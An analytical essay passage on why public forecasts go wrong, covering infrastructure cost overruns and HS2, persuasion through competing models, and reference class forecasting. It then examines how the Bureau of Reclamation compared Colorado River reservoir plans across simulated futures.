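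Experience did not seem to make forecasts more accurate. Cost overruns were about as large at the end of a 70-year period as at the beginning, and rail traffic forecasts did not improve over 30 years. Danish road traffic forecasts got much worse. Traffic fell during the oil crises of the 1970s, and forecasters adjusted their models as if the decline would last. When traffic boomed again in the 1980s, the average error in their forecasts rose from 3% to 55%.

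### Lies, hopes and selection

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued in 2002 that the best explanation for the cost figures was strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately give misleading figures to get projects approved, though they said they had not finally proved it. They ruled out honest mistakes because honest forecasters should overestimate about as often as they underestimate, and should improve with practice. They also doubted that a whole profession could stay sincerely optimistic for 70 years without noticing.

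Both arguments are weaker than they seem, because governments tend to build the projects that look best on paper. Even if every forecast were honest, most approved projects would have underestimated costs, for the same reason that the best-looking of 100 plans is overrated. Practice would not remove this bias unless it made the errors smaller. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge the problem and explain that it is hard to measure because unbuilt projects have no actual cost to compare with the forecast.

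Interviews provide more direct evidence of lying. The planning scholar Martin Wachs spoke to officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American public transport projects. One planner admitted repeatedly raising the passenger forecast and lowering the cost forecast to please a local politician competing for a federal grant. When the line cost more and carried fewer people than promised, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. Other researchers heard similar accounts more than a decade later. But Wachs described most of his evidence as circumstantial, and a few dozen conversations can't show how common the practice is.

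The contrast between rail and roads does not show whether forecasts are biased because promoters lie or because of how schemes are selected. American states receive most of their road money by formula, while rail schemes often have to win a vote or a competitive grant. Rail promoters therefore have more reason to lie, but their schemes also face stiffer selection, which would produce a larger bias even if the promoters were honest.

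Flyvbjerg has softened his position. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) treats self-deception and deliberate deception as complementary explanations. It seems likely that some promoters lied, many were too hopeful and selection made the result worse, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

### What the critics dispute

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attack both the data and the conclusions of the 2002 study. One of their objections is that the study measures overruns from the estimate made when a government decides to build, when designs are still rough. They would measure from the budget in the signed contract, which usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the contract budget is the right starting point for assessing builders, but that the earlier estimate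 is the one that influenced the decision. That reply is convincing if the question is how judges choose between plans.

The critics also attribute overruns to complexity and changes in scope. Los Angeles, for example, planned a cheaper version of its Blue Line and later added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences, so the finished line was arguably a different project. Flyvbjerg's group answers that planners know from experience that some changes like these will happen, even if they can't say which, and should budget for them. The group also suspects that promoters leave out safety and environmental work until it is too late to stop the project. This answer justifies calling the original estimate too low, but it doesn't show that anyone lied. The extra spending on safety also has benefits.

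Finally, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui point out that the 258 projects were not a representative sample. The 2002 study had acknowledged this and argued that the true overruns were probably larger, because managers of badly run projects are less likely to release their figures. The critics cite an Australian think tank, the Grattan Institute, which found that most projects finished close to their announced costs. But the Institute lacked early figures for 68% of projects and assumed that these had no early overrun. It also removed 56 projects with very large overruns. The average overrun in its main data set was still 24%. In an earlier study, Love had found that 55 of 58 Australian projects went over budget.

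Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) continued the argument in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*. They objected to explanations based on the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their own plans even when they know that similar ones have gone badly. They contend that the data supporting these explanations reflect flawed methods. The critics have raised fair doubts about why costs exceed estimates, but their evidence does little to challenge the finding that costs usually exceed them.

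### High Speed 2

High Speed 2 (HS2) is a British railway that was meant to link London with Birmingham, Manchester and Leeds. The first estimate for the whole network was £32.7 billion in 2011 prices, with trains running from 2026, according to LBC's *HS2 could cost more than £100bn and may not open until 2039*. A later estimate was £35 billion to £45 billion in 2019 prices. The government has since abandoned the branches to Leeds and, in 2023, Manchester.

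In May 2026 the government put the cost of HS2 at £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion in 2025 prices, although the line will now stop near Birmingham. It expects the first trains between 2036 and 2039, and the full service from central London between 2040 and 2043. The announcement, *Transport Secretary ends 'era of neglect' on HS2 with thorough reset* (2026), attributes a third of the increase to inflation and the rest to works missing from the original plan, underestimation and inefficiency. Both sides of the academic dispute could use the missing works as evidence, Flyvbjerg's critics to explain the increase and Flyvbjerg to question why the plan omitted them.

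HS2's value had also depended on the sections due to be built last. In 2024, Parliament's spending watchdog found that the railway was very poor value for money without its northern leg, because the first section alone would cost far more than the benefits it would bring (Public Accounts Committee, *Delivering HS2 and Euston*, 2026). Ministers had spent £46.8 billion by March 2026, and they now say that cancelling the railway could cost as much as finishing it.

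A promoter can therefore gain from a low estimate even after everyone has discovered the error. Suppose a council approves a tram line that is forecast to cost 1 billion and bring benefits worth 1.2 billion. After spending 0.9 billion, it learns that the true total cost will be 1.8 billion. Although the line was never worth starting, the council should now finish it, because spending another 0.9 billion will bring benefits worth 1.2 billion.

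The new figures for HS2 are also forecasts. Mark Wild, chief executive of the company building it, told MPs that the budget had doubled in five years but that he was "very confident" in the new ranges (Lancefield and Mansfield, *HS2 boss says cost increase is ‘terrible news’*, 2026). A month later the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, warned that the costs were still highly uncertain and that running the trains more slowly might save less than ministers hoped (Civil Service World, *DfT still faces ‘high level of uncertainty’ over HS2 costs, watchdog warns*, 2026). By November the government was planning to restore the link to Manchester (Vickers, *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link*, 2026).

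### Benefits that arrive after the test

HS2's construction costs are at least becoming visible. Its benefits will be much harder to check, because they stretch over decades. To compare them with costs, economists convert future benefits into present value by discounting them at a fixed rate per year. At a rate r, a benefit of 1 a year for n years has a present value of

(1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

Discounted at 3% a year, sixty years of such benefits are worth 27.7 today. The first twenty years account for 14.9 and the remaining forty for 12.8, or 46% of the total. The first year accounts for only 3.5%. Yet the studies described above measure benefits by traffic or use in that year, or as near to it as the data allow. Flyvbjerg and Bester explain that figures for a project's whole life are rarely, if ever, available. In Britain, governments seldom evaluate projects properly even in the short term,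 according to the Institute for Government's *What's Wrong with Infrastructure Decision Making?* (2023).

A promoter can exploit this without changing the forecast that someone may check. Suppose the tram costs 1 billion up front and brings benefits of 30 million in its first year.

| Claim about later years | Present value of benefits | Share after year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits stay at 30 million a year | 830 million | 46% |
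| Benefits grow by 2% a year | 1,329 million | 60% |

The council should reject the tram if its benefits stay constant and approve it if they grow by 2% a year. The two forecasts are the same for the first year and differ by only about 8% by the fifth, which ordinary errors in traffic forecasts would hide. The only support for the 2% may be a story about how the city will flourish along the route.

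A higher discount rate would reduce the temptation. At 7%, only about 25% of the present value of constant annual benefits comes after year 20. But a higher rate would also lower the estimated value of honestly forecast plans with lasting benefits, such as a flood wall.

Penalties for bad forecasts similarly give forecasters reason to fear being wrong about a project's opening year, but little reason to fear being wrong about 2066. Sydney's Lane Cove toll tunnel went bankrupt after attracting less than half the predicted traffic, and the resulting court case was one of the first over a traffic forecast.

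### One set of facts, several stories

Promoters can also persuade a judge without false figures, by offering an interpretation of facts everyone already knows. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study this mathematically in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their theory, the judge hears several interpretations and adopts the one that makes the known facts most likely. The persuader therefore looks for an interpretation that makes those facts more likely than its rivals do and also leads to the desired decision.

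The main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know the chance that the sixth will succeed and, before taking this record into account, considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the same rate applied to all five companies, the estimate is 57%. The entrepreneur suggests that the rate changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies should count. Counting only those three raises the estimate to 80%.

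In the example, the first interpretation is true, but the entrepreneur's fits the results better. If the success rate never changed, the pattern of two failures followed by three successes is luck, and its probability is 1.7%. If a new rate applied after the second company, the probability is 8.3%. The investor therefore adopts the entrepreneur's false interpretation even after hearing the true one.

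A persuader can achieve only so much in this way. A story that fits the facts very well makes them unsurprising, which gives the judge little reason to change their mind. If rival persuaders compete, they tend to tell stories that fit too well, and the judge ends up close to their original view. Inviting the bus team to answer the tram team may therefore cancel the exaggeration but also prevent the judge from learning much of what they could have learned from the evidence.

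The theory assumes that the judge ignores how many other stories the persuader could have told. A more careful investor could start 80% sure that the rate never changed, and give a 5% chance to a change at each of the four possible points. If she then weighs the five possibilities by how well they fit, her estimate is 64%, much closer to 57% than to 80%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam likewise find that persuasion still works on people who average over stories.

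A short record rules out few claims about how often projects succeed. Suppose a judge will consider any claimed success rate for tram lines that makes the record at least a tenth as likely as the best-fitting rate does. If the record contains one success and one failure, any claim between 3% and 97% passes this test. With ten of each, only claims between 27% and 73% pass. With no record at all, every claim passes, and this is roughly the case for claims about a tram's benefits in its fortieth year.

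More data help only if the persuader cannot choose which data count. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that a longer, noisy history gives the entrepreneur more points at which to claim that conditions changed. Someone promoting a tram could likewise search a list of twenty lines for a recent run of successes and argue that the earlier lines no longer matter.

In *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2023), a persuader can offer several interpretations before the result is known, and the listener adopts whichever fits what happens. Before a tram line opens, for example, its team could say that high passenger numbers would prove the line's worth and that low ones would be normal while the city adjusts. The council might then stay optimistic however many people ride in the first year.

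Competing stories can also differ about what causes what. As Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe it, a model by Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler represents stories as diagrams of cause and effect and assumes that the public prefers hopeful ones. Suppose districts near tram stops have grown faster than others. Perhaps the trams caused the growth, or planners chose districts that were already growing, or new universities attracted both. All three stories can fit the same figures, but on this theory the public favours the first, because only it implies that approving a tram will make a district grow.

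### Asking what happened to similar projects

Reference class forecasting bases an estimate on how similar projects turned out rather than on the proposer's account of the new one. It grew out of a 1979 proposal by Kahneman and Tversky. A forecaster collects comparable past projects, records how far each one missed its estimate, and adjusts the new estimate according to those errors and how much risk the client will accept.

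Suppose ten earlier tram lines exceeded their budgets by 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 90 and 150%, and a new line is estimated at 500 million. To have an even chance of staying within budget, the city should allow for an overrun of 35%, or 675 million in total. To have an 80% chance, it should allow for 60%, or 800 million. The city does not need to know what will go wrong, or whether past promoters lied, were too hopeful or were simply selected because their estimates were low, since the past overruns already include the effects of all three.

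According to Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Britain made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003. The Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* explains that the department uses past projects to adjust for delays and disappointing benefits as well as costs.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that about a dozen independent evaluations support the method. In one of these, Batselier and Vanhoucke used data from real construction projects and found that the method forecast both cost and time better than the alternatives. Flyvbjerg helped develop the method, so he has an interest in its success, but the result is plausible because adjusting for a bias that has persisted for decades should improve forecasts on average.

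HS2 went over budget even though the transport ministry had used reference class forecasting to decide how much money to set aside for risk before the government committed itself to building the line. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable?* argues that the mathematics was sound and blames other problems, such as the team's lack of commercial skill. This defence is only partly convincing, because past projects had weak teams too, and the method is supposed to allow for whatever usually goes wrong. Still, one project can't refute the method, since even a budget with an 80% chance of being enough will be too small one time in five.

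Promoters can also abandon the method, as the planners of Edinburgh's tram line did. They began with a reference class forecast and later returned to conventional estimates, which Flyvbjerg's group considers far too optimistic. Other promoters could keep the method but lower the estimates they submit. A promoter who knows that the city will add 60% to any estimate can submit 312.5 million to get a total of 500 million. The larger overrun will eventually enter the record and raise the adjustment for later projects, but only after the line has opened.

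Choosing the reference class gives a promoter more room to lower the corrected cost. In the 2002 study, railways overran by 45% on average, but those in Europe by 34%. Using the European average would take about 50 million off the corrected cost of a 500 million tram line, and a European city could honestly defend that choice. A promoter might then exclude older lines, or those with inexperienced managers, until only a few flattering examples remained. The entrepreneur who asked the investor to count only the last three companies did the same. When the government announced HS2's new budget, it stressed that the team in charge had also delivered London's Elizabeth Line. That may be a good reason to expect better results, but it also encourages people to judge HS2 by one railway instead of a large class of them. A city can limit such choices by having someone independent define the class before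 seeing the promoter's estimate.

There is hardly any reference class for benefits in distant years. Researchers could start to build one from railways that opened in the 1970s, which now have fifty years of traffic records, wherever the original forecasts survive. Until they do, a city can correct the tram's forecast benefits only with records from opening years. That correction would reduce the constant and growing forecasts by the same percentage, so the growing one would still be worth 60% more.

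## The Colorado River: comparing plans without an agreed forecast

Past flows no longer show how much water the Colorado River will carry, so planners can't use them to correct a forecast the way a city can use the record of earlier trams to correct its estimate for a new one. The river supplies about 40 million people, and the rules for its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expired in 2026. The US Secretary of the Interior decides what replaces them, acting through the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams. Proposals came from the four upstream states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming), the three downstream states (Arizona, California and Nevada), Native American tribes and conservation groups. Every proposal faced the same trade-off, because smaller cuts in water deliveries leave less water in the reservoirs.

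The river's natural flow is the amount it would carry if nobody stored or diverted any water. According to the Grand Canyon Trust (2026), it averaged 15.2 million acre-feet a year in the twentieth century and has averaged 12.2 million in the twenty-first. (An acre-foot supplies about three households for a year.) Scientists expect the river to get drier, but they don't know how much or how fast, and they have no agreed way to estimate how likely each possibility is. Nobody knows how much water people will want, either.

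Planners used to simulate a reservoir under many possible sequences of flow and report the share of sequences in which it fell too low. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that this share depends heavily on which sequences the planners choose. A set that resembles the past 30 years gives a different estimate of risk from one in which flows keep declining. The Bureau says that its earlier projections did not convey the real danger and contributed to inadequate protection against the drought.

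### Testing every plan in 1,200 futures

The Bureau now uses decision making under deep uncertainty, also known in one common form as robust decision making. It first applied the method to the river in a 2012 study with RAND. For the new rules, the work had four steps:

1. Simulate every plan in the same large set of futures. The Bureau combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs, which makes 1,200 futures, and ran each from 2027 to 2060.
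2. Set a goal for acceptable performance. One goal was that Lake Powell should stay above 3,500 feet in every month. That is 10 feet above the level at which Glen Canyon Dam, which holds the lake back, can no longer generate electricity.
3. Count the share of futures in which each plan meets the goal. The Bureau calls this share the plan's robustness.
4. Find the conditions under which each plan fails. An algorithm looks for the measure of river flow, such as the average over the driest ten years, that best separates a plan's failures from its successes.

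The fourth step showed that one plan, called Supply Driven, would probably let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. The driest decade on record at the time, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Someone judging the plan can use this result without accepting anyone's estimate of how likely such a decade is, by asking whether the rules should keep the lake above 3,500 feet if that decade were repeated.

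The third step is more sensitive to the choices behind it. Suppose someone tests two plans in three futures and records the lake's lowest level in feet.

| | Wet future | Middling future | Dry future | Futures above 3,500 | Futures above 3,525 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 3,520 | 3,510 | 3,505 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Plan 2 | 3,580 | 3,550 | 3,450 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

With a threshold of 3,500 feet, Plan 1 is more robust. If the threshold rises by 25 feet, Plan 2 is more robust, because it meets the threshold in two futures and Plan 1 meets it in none. The ranking changes even though the simulated lake levels do not. Counting futures also does not measure how far a plan falls short. Plan 1 misses the higher threshold by 5 to 20 feet, while Plan 2 misses it by 75 feet in the dry future.

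### What the draft found

In January 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation published a draft of *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the environmental impact statement that US law requires before a decision like this. The draft contained more than 100 analyses covering 17 resources, including fish, electricity and air quality. The table shows a few of the results. The percentages are shares of futures, and the ranges for Supply Driven reflect two ways of dividing the cuts between water users.

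| Plan | Lake Powell always above 3,500 feet | Lake Mead always above 975 feet | Dam releases seldom erode sand | Salt always below the limit at Hoover Dam | Largest yearly cut (million acre-feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 20% | 25% | 10% | 77% | 0.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 25% | 58% | 28% | 83% | 1.48 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 82% | 75% | 59% | 80% | 3.0 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 87% | 79% | 20% | 86% | 4.0 |
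| Supply Driven | 24% | 71–80% | 8% | 91–92% | 2.1 |

The law requires the Bureau to include No Action, and the Bureau wrote Basic Coordination as a plan it could carry out without a new agreement. Enhanced Coordination drew on ideas from tribes and federal agencies. Maximum Operational Flexibility drew on a proposal from conservation groups, and Supply Driven drew on proposals and discussions among the states.

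The two plans with the largest possible cuts protect Lake Powell far better than the others. Supply Driven is the worst plan for sand and the best for salt, so a proposer can make it look good or bad by choosing which column to discuss. Counting the columns in which each plan ranks first would not settle the matter, because the Bureau of Reclamation measured salt at three places along the river. Supply Driven ranked first at all three, so the count would credit it three times for much the same thing.

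Each plan's name also refers to a very specific package of measures. According to Sentinel Colorado, the water researcher Brad Udall pointed out that Supply Driven would perform much like the two leading plans if its largest cut rose from 2.1 million acre-feet to 3 or 4 million. Its low score at Lake Powell is therefore evidence that the cuts in the tested version were too small, but not necessarily that tying releases to recent flows is a bad idea.

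### The same plans in a different order

The draft did not recommend a plan, because the Bureau still hoped the states would agree on one. They didn't, and the final statement in July 2026 added the Bureau's own plan. This "preferred alternative" sets limits for ten years, within which the Bureau will write detailed rules about every two years. Before the final statement, the Bureau had mostly tested other people's ideas. Now the Bureau, which ran the world model and advised the judge, had also proposed the leading plan.

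The final version of the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) used 400 futures and reported results for 2027 to 2039. Lake Powell stayed above 3,500 feet throughout that period in 94% of futures under Maximum Operational Flexibility, 58% under the preferred plan, 35% under Supply Driven and 19% under Basic Coordination. Basic Coordination was 16 percentage points behind Supply Driven, although it had been one point ahead in the draft on what appears to be the same test.

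The two plans rank in the opposite order in another part of the final statement, where the Bureau of Reclamation calls Supply Driven the most vulnerable of the new plans at Lake Powell. It is likely to fail in the first ten years if the river averages 12.5 million acre-feet or less, compared with 11.9 million for Basic Coordination. Supporters of Supply Driven can quote the 35% and opponents the 12.5 million, though both results could be right. They cover slightly different periods, and in the draft the Bureau had set each flow figure so that about 90% of the futures above it were successes. A plan may need a lot of water to be reliably safe and still narrowly succeed in many drier futures.

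In the draft, small changes to a goal could also change which plan did better. No Action did worse than Supply Driven when Lake Powell had to stay above 3,500 feet all the time (20% against 24%). It did better (40% against 35%) on a water-quality test that required only that the lake stay above 3,490 feet, with enough oxygen in the water leaving the dam, in 90% of years. The oxygen requirement may explain part of the reversal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the threshold.

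Publishing results for several thresholds makes it harder to pick a convenient one. The Bureau of Reclamation partly did this in its technical appendix on water, which varies the share of months in which Lake Powell must stay above 3,500 feet and shows how often each plan meets each requirement. Whoever judges the plans could also ask people with no stake in the outcome to set the thresholds before anyone runs the simulations.

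### Which futures count, and for how much

Every plan is tested against the same river flows, so no one proposing a plan can assume a convenient run of wet years. The upstream and downstream states each submitted a plan in 2024 and later revised it. The Bureau of Reclamation (2026) ran both plans through preliminary simulations and concluded that neither was an appropriate basis for operating the two reservoirs together.

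The Bureau of Reclamation still had to choose which futures to consider. *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes how the bureau selected the 400 flow sequences from several larger collections. The bureau aimed to cover a broad range with few gaps, including conditions outside the historical record. Even so, some experts told Aspen Journalism that the draft's flow estimates did not allow for the scarcity that climate change will bring.

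Counting futures also treats them as equally likely, even if nobody intends it. As with the tram's equal odds earlier, the ranking can then depend on how someone has divided up the possibilities. Suppose one plan keeps a reservoir full and fails only in wet futures, when the water spills over, while another keeps it low and fails only in dry ones. With 60 dry futures and 40 wet ones, the first plan wins by 60% to 40%. If someone adds 50 more wet futures, without having learned anything new about the river, the second plan wins by 60% to 40%.

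The Bureau would reply that its percentages are for ranking plans, not for estimating the chance of success. That only partly answers the objection, because in this example the weights change the ranking too. The weights matter much less when one plan succeeds in every future where the other does. In the draft, Enhanced Coordination was likely to fail at Lake Powell only if the river averaged 9.7 million acre-feet or less over 20 years, while Supply Driven was likely to fail at 13.9 million. Almost any weighting of the futures would put Enhanced Coordination first on this measure, so someone comparing the plans can trust this part of the ranking without knowing how dry the future will be.

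It is hard to keep people from reading the percentages as probabilities, and the Bureau of Reclamation's own wording encourages it. In its draft results table, the Bureau wrote that the higher the percentage, "the more likely" Lake Powell is to stay high enough to generate power. In the final statement, it called the preferred plan "reasonably unlikely" to be vulnerable within ten years. The plan should fail at Lake Powell only if flows average 10.1 million acre-feet or less, about 15% below the driest decade on record. Yet it fails there in 42% of the simulated futures to 2039.

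The two descriptions leave very different impressions. "Reasonably unlikely" is based on the historical record, which is relevant evidence, but the method was developed because that record has become a poor guide to the future. The Bureau of Reclamation also says the decade ending in 2026 will probably set a new low of about 11.5 million acre-feet. The margin measured from that low is about 12%.

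Labels can also affect how dry a future seems. The draft labeled a 20-year average of 12 to 14 million acre-feet "Average" and 10 to 12 million "Dry". The final statement used ten-year averages and narrower groups, including "Driest Historical" for 11 to 12 million and "Drier than Historical" for 10 to 11 million. The new names show more clearly how each group compares with the past, but they may also make a future of 10.5 million sound remote, even though it is only 1 million below the average for the decade that just ended.

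The Bureau of Reclamation built a website where anyone could design a plan, choose goals and test the plan in thousands of futures. By November 2025, according to the Bureau, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies. The site played a major role in shaping Maximum Operational Flexibility. This is evidence that people used the method, but not that they chose better than they would have with a single forecast. To find out, researchers could give one group the counts across many futures and another group a forecast, then compare how well the plans they choose perform in futures neither group has seen.

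### What the states argued about

In public, the states have argued mostly about law and fairness. According to Duhownik's *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts*, the upstream states refused mandatory cuts, saying they hold senior rights. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, accused the federal government of solving the crisis "on the backs of our families, farmers, and businesses" and said the upstream states owe Arizona water. In FOX 13 News' *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired, what happens next?* (2026), the speaker of Utah's House argued that the upstream states had taken cuts for a century while the downstream states had not had to. Utah's river commissioner, Gene Shawcroft, said his state was already short of water because the mountains had no snow.

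Some groups did use the simulations in their arguments. In a comment published by Audubon (2026), a coalition said the draft showed that temporary emergency measures were not a viable long-term strategy. Conservationists had good reason to cite the results, since the plan based on conservation groups' ideas scored best at Lake Powell. The states may also have used the simulations more in private than in statements meant for voters and courts.

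The states had reason to turn to legal claims beyond the vagueness of the forecasts. The simulations can show how large the cuts must be to protect a reservoir, but not who should bear them. In the driest futures, Basic Coordination typically takes 41% of Arizona's allocation and none of California's, while Enhanced Coordination takes about 33% from each. Even with a perfect forecast, the two states could still disagree about how to divide the cuts. Their legal rights are relevant to that decision in a way that a flattering description of a plan is not.

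The Department of the Interior adopted the ten-year framework and the first two-year rules on 21 August 2026 (*Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). The downstream states must cut their use by 3.5 million acre-feet over two years, while the upstream states face no mandatory cuts. Nevada, which could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet a year, sued three days later (Heath, *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*, 2026). Arizona joined the suit in October.

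The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, filed another suit in December. According to La Nación's *Lawsuit challenges new Colorado River rules*, the group says that the Bureau never seriously studied how Glen Canyon Dam would work as the river shrinks, or considered options to bypass the dam. The Bureau simulated flows up to 42% below the driest decade on record, but all its plans keep the dam in operation, so the simulations can't show the merits of bypassing it.

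The three downstream states have been trying to replace the federal division of cuts with one that is easier on Arizona. California's share would be 440,000 acre-feet, and its water agencies disagree about which of them should give up the water. Bill Hasencamp of the Metropolitan Water District, which serves 19 million people in southern California, said the state's negotiators "got ahead of" the agencies that would have to save the water (KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026)). The three states sent the federal government a draft in late November that included California's full contribution. As of 2 December, the Imperial Irrigation District, the river's largest user, was not part of the deal, and Metropolitan's board had not approved making up the difference, according to KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty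 in California remains* (2026).

For 2027 and 2028, the Bureau of Reclamation's simulations of its preferred plan already divide the first 1.5 million acre-feet of yearly cuts the way the downstream states proposed in May, although that deal is unfinished. If it fails, the Secretary can still impose cuts according to legal priority, so the simulations' predictions would be further off for each state's losses than for lake levels.
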